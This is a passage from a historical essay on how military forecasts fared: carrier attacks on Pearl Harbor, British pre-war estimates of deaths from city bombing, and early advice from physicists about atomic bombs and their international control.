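The umpires ruled that the submarine had done 19% damage to the Saratoga and that Yarnell had lost 26 of the 139 planes his table listed for the raid. After another air battle on 10 February, they ruled that the Saratoga's flight deck was out of action and that he had 52 aircraft left. They concluded that carriers probably could not attack Oahu "in the face of strong defensive aviation" without risking serious damage and heavy losses.

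Yarnell objected that umpires often worked from incomplete information and artificial rules. He estimated that his first raid would have wrecked Ford Island as an air base, and that his operations as a whole would have won undisputed control of the air. He had a point about the losses, since the Japanese lost 29 of about 350 planes in 1941, or 8%, less than half the rate the umpires imposed. But the defenders of 1932 knew that an exercise was under way, while those of 1941 were at peace. The umpires may therefore have set a higher rate because they assumed an alert defence, rather than to protect the battleships.

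Yarnell did not predict the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor either. He wrote that an enemy would most likely use the outlying islands as air bases and keep its carriers out of range. He thought it unlikely that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences, but Japan used six in the attack.

According to the Army War College's War Room, senior admirals concluded from Yarnell's exercise that the next war would require more carriers and aircraft, with more warships to protect them. An American Heritage article says that the battleship admirals outvoted Yarnell, and presents his later command of the Asiatic Fleet as a penalty for speaking out, though the post made him a full admiral, which casts doubt on that interpretation. The same article says that Japanese observers reported the raid to Tokyo, and that a 1936 Japanese Navy War College study recommended opening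 a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

### Taranto and the depth of the harbour

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British biplanes from the carrier Illustrious attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. They put three battleships out of action and lost two aircraft. American officers saw at once that a similar attack could happen in Hawaii. On 24 January 1941 Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, listing the dangers to Pearl Harbor in order of importance and probability. He put bombing from the air first and air-launched torpedoes second, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's report (*Critical Period*, ibiblio).

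A torpedo dropped from a plane plunges before it levels out, so in a shallow harbour it may stick in the mud. In February 1941 the Navy Department told the fleet that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop a torpedo successfully. It understood that the British had dropped most of their torpedoes at Taranto in 78 to 90 feet of water. Pearl Harbor was about 40 feet deep, so its commanders saw little need for anti-torpedo nets, which would also have obstructed the crowded harbour.

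In June the Department corrected itself, writing that newer torpedoes could run in much shallower water and that no anchorage was safe merely because of its depth. But it added that attacks were much more likely in water at least 60 feet deep. A commander who had already decided against nets could easily read this as confirming his decision. Japanese engineers meanwhile fitted wooden fins to their torpedoes so that they would plunge less deeply when dropped. Forty planes carried these torpedoes to Pearl Harbor, where the torpedoes sank the Oklahoma, the West Virginia and the California. Other planes bombed from high altitude, a method that rarely worked against ships at sea but succeeded against ships at anchor, and one bomb blew up the Arizona.

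On 31 March 1941 the two air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, signed the most accurate forecast of all. They wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu was from the air, that it would probably come from carriers within 300 miles, and that at dawn it could well achieve complete surprise. When the Japanese attacked that December, they launched their aircraft from carriers about 230 miles away.

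| Forecast | Where the planes come from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1924 | Niihau and Midway | 7:30 a.m., no date |
| Yarnell, 1932 | Probably outlying islands | No date |
| Martin and Bellinger, March 1941 | Carriers within 300 miles | Probably dawn, no date |
| The attack | Six carriers, about 230 miles away | 7:55 a.m., 7 December 1941 |

Martin and Bellinger recommended daily patrols in every direction, but warned that they could keep these up only for a very short time and would have to wait until intelligence narrowed down the date. The Navy had too few planes to search for longer. Carriers 700 miles away at dusk could be within range by dawn, and a circle of that radius has a circumference of about 4,400 miles. If the crew of each plane could watch a strip 50 miles wide, a full search would take 88 planes every day. The Navy had roughly 80 patrol planes in the Hawaiian area,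 including those under repair. The commanders in Hawaii believed the forecast, but they could keep up full patrols for only a few days.

### Signals, noise and the missing date

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied what officials knew before the attack. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy move, and "noise" for the mass of other evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. She argued that the United States had plenty of signals, but that officials could pick them out from the noise only after they knew what had happened.

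Knox illustrates the problem. When he reached Hawaii a few days after the attack, he said, "No one in Washington expected an attack". The Army Pearl Harbor Board found the contrast with his January letter startling, but the two statements are compatible:

P(air raid on Hawaii this week) = P(war this week) × P(Hawaii attacked at the start, given war) × P(by air, given an attack on Hawaii)

Knox's ranking was about the last factor. Suppose an official in early December put the three factors at 50%, 5% and 90%. He would be nearly sure that any attack on Hawaii would come by air, but would put the chance of a raid that week at about 2%.

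Only the middle factor mattered, and most of the evidence hardly affected it. A clue raises the probability of an attack on Hawaii only if it is more likely when Hawaii is a target than when it isn't. Japanese troopships were heading for South-East Asia, as they would have been whether or not Hawaii was a target. American naval intelligence had lost track of at least four Japanese carriers, but carriers had gone silent before while in home waters. Even a clue that was twice as likely when Hawaii was a target would have raised a 5% probability only to about 10%.

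Officials watched most closely the places where they expected an attack. The Navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as possible targets. According to the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018), Stimson recorded that Japan was concentrating forces in its mandated islands, south-west of Hawaii, and the Army arranged for two bombers to photograph them. The flight never took place, and the Japanese carriers approached Hawaii from the north. The Pacific Fleet's two available carriers were away delivering Marine aircraft to Midway and Wake, partly to protect the route by which bombers were reaching the Philippines. According to a U.S. Navy history, commanders kept the battleships in port, which seemed safer, largely because exercises had shown how weak the ships' anti-aircraft fire was.

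The Army Pearl Harbor Board judged Washington more harshly than Wohlstetter did. It found that Washington had a "reasonably complete disclosure" of Japanese plans and intentions. That is too strong, because none of the diplomatic messages the Americans were decoding stated that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. But one was a real signal, a September request from Tokyo for its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Washington decoded the request in October. Noise may explain why analysts there underrated it, but the commanders in Hawaii could not judge it because Washington did not send it to them.

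Pearl Harbor was therefore mainly a failure to identify the time and place of the attack. American officers had foreseen carrier raids, practised them and written them into plans. But they misjudged how deep the water had to be for a torpedo attack and how many carriers Japan would risk, and the first mistake led to the loss of several battleships.

Knowing when an attack would come might not have been enough either. Nine hours after Pearl Harbor, Japanese planes caught American aircraft on the ground in the Philippines and destroyed or damaged about 100 of them (Air Force Magazine, 2016). The commanders there knew the war had started, and the war warning had named the Philippines. They had sent their bombers up that morning to keep them safe, but had not decided in time whether to attack Japanese bases on Formosa. The bombers had landed to refuel when the Japanese arrived.

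## The bombing of cities: warnings that were believed and overstated

While American officers argued about whether aircraft could sink a battleship, most people in Britain came to believe that aircraft could destroy London. During the First World War, a few writers began to claim that an enemy could bomb Britain's cities so heavily at the start of a war that the country would collapse within days or weeks. *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2009) finds that this theory of the "knock-out blow" became a consensus in the 1920s and almost an orthodoxy in the 1930s, when both pacifists and militarists accepted it. Ministers also believed the theory and planned for such an attack, but their forecast of deaths was about ten times too high.

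### Douhet, the Air Staff and Baldwin

The best-known theorist of city bombing was Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. He expected large bomber fleets to attack the enemy's main cities as soon as war began and cause so much destruction and disorder that the enemy would give up. He thought this more humane than trench warfare because a short war would kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the millions killed in the First World War.

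Douhet reckoned that ten tons of bombs would destroy a target 500 metres across, assuming that each 100-kilogram bomb would destroy everything in a circle 50 metres across. (*Inflated by Air* (Corum, 1998) gives 50 metres as the radius, but the total works only if it is the diameter.) The target has 100 times the area of the circle, so it needs 100 bombs, which five aircraft could carry. Douhet doubled the number of aircraft to be safe. If 100 bombs fell at random inside the target, many of the circles would overlap and about 63% of the target would be destroyed, while 200 bombs would destroy about 86%. His margin was therefore sensible for bombs that hit the target, but the calculation leaves out bombs that miss and bombers that never reach it.

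The British Air Staff, the senior officers who planned for the Royal Air Force (RAF), made similar forecasts. In 1922, during a brief scare about war with France, they estimated that 1,000 French aircraft could cause 20,000 civilian casualties in London in a week.

Stanley Baldwin, a former Prime Minister then serving as a senior minister, gave the most famous warning. On 10 November 1932 he told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that defenders would have too much sky to search around any large town, according to the text reproduced in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020).

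The introduction to Baldwin's *The Air Threat* (1932) points out that he was speaking about disarmament, but supporters of the bomber often borrowed his words. When Baldwin later argued for a stronger air force, the Labour opposition quoted the sentence back at him. *It's that quote again — II* (2019) observes that neither side disputed the claim. Baldwin took it to mean that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it to mean that armaments were futile.

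### Fifty casualties per ton

Richard Titmuss traced the official estimate of casualties in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of the British official history of the war. According to its first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, the Air Staff settled in 1924 on a figure of 50 casualties for each ton of bombs that fell on a crowded city, and expected a third of them to die. The figure came from 16 German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918.

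The Air Staff's tonnage estimates then rose. The worst German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. In 1924 the Air Staff thought an enemy might drop 100 tons in the first 24 hours, and in 1934 they raised the daily maximum to 150. In 1937 they projected a German force of 1,710 bombers that could carry 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third would attack France, deducted more for defences, weather and losses, and arrived at 644 tons a day. They added that the Germans might attempt 3,500 tons on the first day.

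In the same year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed an attack lasting 60 days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. Those totals imply about 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure:

deaths = tons per day × days × casualties per ton × share killed

600 × 60 × 50 × 1/3 = 600,000

The figure of 50 casualties per ton is the weakest number in this calculation, as Titmuss shows in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and another 28 people had been killed or injured in a rush for a shelter. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the later tonnage lowers the rate to 38. More than 40% of the casualties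 also came from just two raids, so slightly better luck in 1918 would have changed the forecasts of the next twenty years.

Other figures from the same war were much lower. For Britain as a whole, German bombs had caused 16 casualties per ton. British bombers had dropped 543 tons on German cities in 1918 and, by Corum's figures, killed or wounded 1,177 people, or about two per ton. The Air Staff had a reason to prefer the London figure, because London was crowded and they expected it to be the main target. But with figures ranging from two to 50, they should have realized how little they knew.

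Hardly anyone outside the Air Staff could challenge the casualties-per-ton multiplier. The Ministry of Health had no expertise on bombing and had to accept the figure it was given. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the number came from but kept using it. At the end of 1938 the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a higher figure, 72 casualties per ton, based on reports of a few raids on Barcelona that March.

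### The forecast and the war

German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the whole war, and the estimated weight of the attack was 71,000 tons. Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* also gives a rate for night raids on large cities, where each ton killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. These figures make it possible to see where the forecast went wrong:

| Calculation | Tons of bombs | Killed per ton | Killed |
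|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1937 | 36,000 | 16.7 | 600,000 |
| Same tonnage, wartime rate in large cities | 36,000 | 4 to 5 | 144,000 to 180,000 |
| Same tonnage, wartime rate for the whole country | 36,000 | 0.85 | 30,000 |
| The actual war | 71,000 | 0.85 | 60,000 |

The pre-war formulas overstated deaths in large cities by a factor of about four. Corum gives a factor of twenty, which is true of Britain as a whole but compares a forecast for crowded cities with an average that includes bombs on fields and villages. A forecaster who corrected the fourfold error but trusted the Air Staff's tonnage would still have predicted more than twice as many bombing deaths in two months as Britain suffered in the whole war.

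Germany eventually dropped about twice the expected weight of bombs, but over more than five years and across the whole country. Piloted aircraft dropped less than 10,000 tons on London during the war, roughly what the Air Ministry had expected to fall there in the first fortnight. Holman's *Repost* (2008) combines the most pessimistic official assumptions of the late 1930s, which together give more than two million people killed or seriously wounded in two months. On his graphs, this scenario is about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the real bombing.

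Precautions saved some of the people the forecast had expected to die. In the London region, casualties per ton of bombs ranged from about three in thinly populated districts to about 20 in the most crowded ones, so moving people even a few miles out made them much safer. Titmuss accepts that shelters and evacuation helped, but thinks technical reasons alone cannot explain such a wide gap between forecast and outcome. He also blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on explosives and an exaggerated idea of German strength. The German air force had concentrated on supporting the army and had to improvise its campaign against Britain in 1940.

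The theorists correctly predicted that bombers would reach cities hundreds of miles behind the front, attack them deliberately, and carry far heavier loads than in 1918. By 1945, bombers had left the great cities of Germany and Japan in ruins. The Allies dropped about 540,000 tons on German cities, 15 times the weight in the British forecast, and killed between 420,000 and 500,000 civilians. American investigators estimated that conventional bombing killed 210,000 people in Japan, but Japanese official figures are much higher.

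But the theorists expected this to take days or weeks. Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians in the whole war, the same number that the British committee had expected to die in Britain alone in 60 days. Germany kept fighting despite its losses until Allied armies occupied it. Tami Davis Biddle concludes in *Air Power and Warfare* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2019) that civilians are often more resilient, and war economies more adaptable, than air power theorists expect. She credits Douhet with one lasting insight, that command of the air gives a country an immense advantage in conventional war.

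### The panic that did not come

Planners feared panic as much as deaths. Churchill told the Commons in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. In 1938, 18 psychiatrists reported to the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that would have meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions in six months.

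The evidence for this was thin. A committee in 1924 had relied partly on reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in underground stations on one night in 1918. The committee treated this as a sign of weak morale, but going underground during an air raid is sensible, especially in a city with almost no other shelters.

According to Titmuss's chapter *Argument of Strain*, the number of patients with neurotic illnesses at hospitals and clinics fell when the bombs came, suicides also fell, and convictions for drunkenness dropped by more than half. Investigators found that people missed work mainly because bombs had damaged their homes. Officials were at first alarmed that thousands of people walked out of some cities every evening to sleep in the country, but those whose homes were not seriously damaged missed no more work than their neighbours who stayed.

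Titmuss's account may be somewhat too cheerful, and Croft (2016) notes in *Rethinking civilian neuroses in the Second World War* that historians have rarely challenged it. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues find little sign of a rise in admissions for mental illness, but point out that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital. Some distress may have appeared as stomach complaints and exhaustion. Even so, any hidden distress was very different from the mass breakdown the psychiatrists had predicted, and it did not stop the country from functioning.

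The fear of death and panic also distracted planners from the more ordinary problem of homelessness. One ton of explosive on a built-up area destroyed ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at some time. Before the war the government had underestimated how much damage each ton would do to houses, and it had made little provision for uninjured people who had nowhere to sleep.

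### What governments bought

The government believed the warnings of a knock-out blow and prepared extensively. By 1937 factories were assembling 150,000 gas masks a week. The government planned to evacuate mothers and children, distributed shelters, and divided the country into regions that could govern themselves if the central government in London could no longer function. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

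Some of these preparations, including the shelters and the evacuation scheme, saved lives, but others were useless or harmful. The police wanted 17,000 regular soldiers to control the crowds fleeing London, but the army needed its soldiers for other wartime duties. Corum reports that the government planned 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000 at once. Hospitals sent patients home untreated to make room for the expected wounded, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950).

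Radar was the most valuable response, and it provided a defence that Baldwin had said could not exist. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt showed that an aircraft reflects enough of a radio signal for a receiver on the ground to detect it. By 1940 a chain of radar stations along the coast was sending reports to control rooms, where controllers directed fighters towards the approaching bombers. Fighters no longer had to patrol every part of the sky to find them, which was the problem Baldwin had described.

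Radar did not stop every bomber, and it didn't need to. If a defence shoots down a tenth of the attackers on each raid, 90% get through every time. But without replacements, the attacker has only 12% of its force left after 20 raids:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

Baldwin's sentence is about a single raid, but the knock-out blow required a campaign. Daylight losses helped push the Germans into bombing mostly at night from the autumn of 1940. British fighters could seldom find the bombers in the dark that winter, so for several months they nearly always got through. London still did not collapse, which suggests that the larger mistakes were about casualties and morale.

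The Air Staff had instead wanted a bomber force strong enough to deter Germany, and ministers had to press them to give more weight to fighters, which were also cheaper. This fits Posen's theory that civilians intervene in military doctrine when the danger of war grows. The bombers did not deter Hitler. Donald Watt, a historian whose work Peden reviews in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, argues that Churchill's emphasis on air rearmament was based on the mistaken assumption that the Germans feared bombing as much as the British did.

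According to Biddle's *Rhetoric and reality in air warfare* (2002), by the time the bombers' weaknesses became clear, Britain and the United States had invested so much in them that they saw little choice but to make them work. From 1942 the RAF bombed German industrial cities partly to break civilian morale. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942* traces the origins of this policy. German bombing had already failed to break morale in London, but the RAF could argue that it would drop far more bombs than Germany had.

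### Fear and the Munich agreement

In late September 1938 Hitler was demanding part of Czechoslovakia, and many people in Britain thought the knock-out blow was only days away. *Monday, 26 September 1938* (2008) quotes a Daily Mail report that hundreds of thousands of people in and around London had gone to be fitted for gas masks the day before. Workmen dug trenches in Hyde Park. Hundreds of thousands fled London, according to the later book version of *The Next War in the Air*. At Munich, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain agreed to let Germany take the territory, and crowds cheered him when he came home.

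Uri Bialer's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980) makes the strongest case that fear of bombing shaped British policy. Holman's 2005 review, which has the same title, summarises the argument. Ministers largely shared the public's fear, and by early 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence expected a German knock-out blow in any future war. The government therefore put the RAF ahead of the army, and planned to spend more of the army's money on anti-aircraft guns than on troops for the Continent. It also kept seeking an international agreement to limit bombing until 1939, long after Germany had lost interest. In Bialer's view, years of warnings had produced a state of mind that left ministers little room to resist Hitler.

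A. J. P. Taylor disagreed, arguing in 1961 that Chamberlain acted because he thought the German speakers of Czechoslovakia had a just claim, not because of military weakness or fear of air attack. Grimwood (1996) argues in *Aftermath of Munich* that Chamberlain did fear a knock-out blow, but mainly wanted to prevent a war that he abhorred. He was not simply postponing it until Britain had rearmed, though he sped up work on fighters, guns and civil defence after Munich.

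The events of 1939 suggest that fear of bombing alone does not explain why Chamberlain negotiated in 1938. In March 1939 the Air Ministry was predicting an average of 700 tons of bombs a day, slightly more than in 1937, yet Chamberlain declared war that September. By then Hitler had broken his promises by occupying Prague, and Britain's air defences had improved. Bialer is probably right that fear narrowed the options ministers would consider in 1938, and fear also helps to explain the public's relief. But Chamberlain hated war for other reasons too, and he would probably have tried to negotiate even if the Air Staff had used a multiplier of 16.

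A more accurate forecast might also have led to a weaker defence. Peden notes that Britain won the Battle of Britain with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered. If ministers had expected a tenth as many deaths, they might have ordered fewer fighters or ordered them later. But John Charmley argues that if the government had expanded the air force as quickly as Churchill wanted, it would have filled its squadrons with aircraft that were obsolete by 1940.

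### Why people believed it

Fisher's forecast of submarine warfare was much more accurate than the Air Staff's forecast of bombing, yet the Admiralty did little about it. Bloch correctly predicted trench warfare, but armies still planned to attack. The warning about bombing passed all four stages, from notice to action, even though its predicted death toll was ten times too high. In these cases, how persuasive a warning was had little to do with its accuracy.

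The warning about bombing was vivid. Sheffield (2013), in *Death from the skies*, cites the 1936 film *Things to Come*, in which bombing brings down civilisation, as typical of the fear. Newspapers were the public's main source of information on the subject, according to Holman (2011), in *The air panic of 1935*. Vivid images can explain why the public noticed the danger of bombing, but not why departments spent money on it, since Doyle's story about submarines had also been vivid and changed no policy.

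A single number was more useful to officials than the dozens of figures Bloch had offered, which his readers could admire or dispute without having to act on them. Anyone planning hospitals, graves or compensation could multiply a tonnage of bombs by 50 to estimate casualties.

The biggest difference was that an armed service sponsored the warning and gained from it. Mitchell's forecasts about aircraft had threatened the American navy, and Bloch had told generals that their profession was pointless. The Air Staff were warning about the weapon they commanded, and the more dangerous it seemed, the stronger their case for funding. They need not have been dishonest, since the psychiatrists and most of the press were just as gloomy and had much less to gain from bombers. But an officer who found that the multiplier was too high had little reason to say so.

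The government could also respond by buying masks, shelters and aircraft, without asking any department to abandon its main purpose. People with opposing views on air forces could use the warning too. In a privately run ballot of the mid-1930s, ten million of twelve million voters supported abolishing air forces, while 44 of 62 British newspapers wanted an air force as strong as any other country's. Both groups had reason to repeat the most frightening forecasts, so hardly anyone in politics had an interest in checking them.

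In mid-1939 the Home Office received fuller figures from Barcelona. Over nearly the whole of the Spanish Civil War, 730 tons of bombs had caused about 17 casualties per ton, close to the rate British cities later suffered. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the departments still planning on 50 or 72 casualties per ton ever saw these figures.

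## Early nuclear warnings: secrecy, timing and rivalry between states

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in the United States, helped persuade the American government to investigate atomic bombs. In 1945 he and six colleagues urged the government not to make a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Officials slowly acted on the first warning but went ahead with the attack despite the second. Physicists had far more standing in Washington in 1945 than in 1939, so a lack of credibility cannot explain why their later advice failed.

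### The advice to build

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Early in 1939 physicists realised that a chain reaction of this kind might power a bomb. In March George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to talk to its officials. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed, but that nothing else came of the meeting.

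That summer Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, that Germany seemed to be working on the problem, and that the United States should do the same. Alexander Sachs, an economist and a friend of the President, did not present the letter until 11 October. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with the war in Europe. The Library of Congress (2020) says that Sachs held the letter back until he could get a meeting, because he feared that Roosevelt would otherwise overlook or misunderstand it. Both may be true, since Sachs had to wait until Roosevelt had time to meet him.

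Sachs was right to insist on going in person. At the first meeting Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about money, but Sachs came back for breakfast the next day and convinced him. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) told Einstein on 19 October that he had convened a board to investigate. The board recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, but according to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015), it approved only $6,000.

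The President had noticed Einstein's warning and believed it, but Einstein could not tell him how much uranium a bomb would need or what it would cost. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, supplied much of this missing information. In March 1940, in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they told the British government that a "super-bomb" could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They thought the best reply to an enemy with such a bomb would be to threaten him with another (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, 2013).

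Frisch and Peierls's professor, Mark Oliphant, passed their memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who advised the government on air warfare. Tizard had a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, set up to examine it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the rules barred the two men from joining because they were refugees, so the chairman made them consultants. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and would need only a small quantity of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily.

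Washington was slow to learn of this work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the British sent the Frisch-Peierls memorandum there, but American physicists did not see it. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of Roosevelt's uranium committee, locked the MAUD reports away. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, feared that the work would produce power but no weapon during the war. His deputy, James Conant, had wanted to shelve it until after the war.

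A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and Conant by another route in July 1941, a few days after an American review had disappointed Bush (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). By September Conant was saying that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, the United States had to make it first (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014)). Bush saw Roosevelt on 9 October, almost exactly two years after Sachs had, and got permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. In November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Bush had put people in charge of the work before Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942 (Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the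 Bomb*).

The delay ended two months before Pearl Harbor, when Bush obtained the permission he sought. The attack then gave the project urgency and money. The decisive change came when a committee of respected physicists turned an alarming possibility into an engineering estimate and Bush, who could see the President, adopted it. The advice was also easy for a government to take because it required no one to give up a weapon or trust an enemy. Because people feared Germany, they treated doubts about whether a bomb would work as reasons to investigate.

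That fear was reasonable in 1939 but proved exaggerated. The team of the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had not managed a self-sustaining chain reaction when the Americans captured him, although Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that he was on the verge of building a bomb. Like the British warnings about bombing, the advice to build a bomb succeeded even though it rested on an overestimate of the enemy.

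### The advice to hold back

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his warning to Churchill and Roosevelt, the two people best able to act on it. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready and to begin negotiating over its control. He met Churchill in May 1944, sent him a follow-up letter on 22 May (Bohr (1944), *Bohr Letter to Churchill*), and met Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security. He did not explain how control would work, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the period for lessons about technologies such as artificial intelligence.

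Roosevelt was encouraging. According to *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, he said that Stalin might be enough of a realist to cooperate, and he promised to raise the idea with Churchill. In September, the two leaders agreed on a short memorandum at Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park. They wrote in it that the suggestion of informing the world "is not accepted", and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*).

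Bohr had little chance of persuading Churchill, who already expected a race with the Soviet Union and wanted Britain and America to win it. Churchill saw the race that Bohr feared as a reason to keep the bomb secret. In August 1943 the British and American governments had also promised not to tell any third country about the bomb without each other's consent. To follow Bohr's advice, Roosevelt would therefore have had to persuade Churchill or break the agreement.

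Secrecy then kept the decision from the officials who were supposed to plan for it. Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park memorandum to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Less than two weeks later, Bush and Conant proposed an international body with access to every nuclear laboratory and factory. They gave the proposal to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but nobody forwarded it to Roosevelt. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing of what the two leaders had agreed. American officials had no authenticated copy of the memorandum, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. According to a U.S. Army history, the possibility of atomic weapons never entered military planners' deliberations.

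Secrecy was much less effective against Stalin, who already knew what Bohr was proposing to tell him. He had known about the British project since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), more than three years before Truman heard of the American one.

Szilard's second warning came from a committee at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck. On 11 June 1945 Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, told the government that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. They added that having more bombs would not make the country safe, since a frightened rival might strike first and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. Without a treaty, they saw no protection except scattering those cities and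 factories across the country.

The physicists argued that if international control was achievable, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If control was not achievable, they thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, because revealing the bomb would start the arms race. Both were arguments against a surprise attack. To decide whether to hold a demonstration, however, an official had to judge how the Soviet Union would behave, and the physicists said they could not speak with authority on international policy.

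The government had decided on an attack before it received the report. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town. Franck left it with an assistant, and historians are not sure that Stimson ever saw it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

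Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and the danger that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. The first complaint was unfair, because Franck and his colleagues had written that the loss of trust and the horror abroad might outweigh the saving of American lives. The second was a serious argument, and their only good answer to it was the demonstration.

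The Interim Committee asked four physicists, Compton, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, whether there was an alternative to using the bomb on Japan. On 16 June they replied that they saw none, because they did not believe a technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. The committee agreed on 21 June. The physicists' reply, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation. Truman barely followed this advice. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July he mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force but said nothing about controlling it.

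Szilard next organised a petition against using the bomb before Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Sixty-nine people signed it in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck report, later said that the scientists felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". They couldn't appeal to the public either, because the report was secret. Censors inked out parts of its six copies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a censored version in May 1946, nine months after the bombs fell.

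Stimson himself gave the last of these warnings, and it reached the President. At Potsdam he had advised against sharing the bomb with a police state, but by 11 September 1945 he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only increase Soviet distrust. He wrote, "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him." He wanted the United States to talk to Britain, then go directly to Moscow and offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. He thought the Soviet leaders would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously.

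Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, the day Stimson retired. One of those present told Truman afterwards that he was in "thorough agreement" with it (*Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*). But the administration chose the route Stimson had advised against. In November the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to work through the United Nations, and they took that proposal to Moscow in December. Stimson may already have been too late. According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme four years and nine days before the first Soviet test. That puts the order on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum.

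### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 | One to two years early |
| General Groves, head of the bomb project | May 1945 | About 1965 | 16 years late |
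| Industrialists advising the Interim Committee | June 1945 | 1948–55 | Within the range |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49, counting from Hiroshima | Right |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 1949–65 | At the early end of the range |
| Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 | Two years late |
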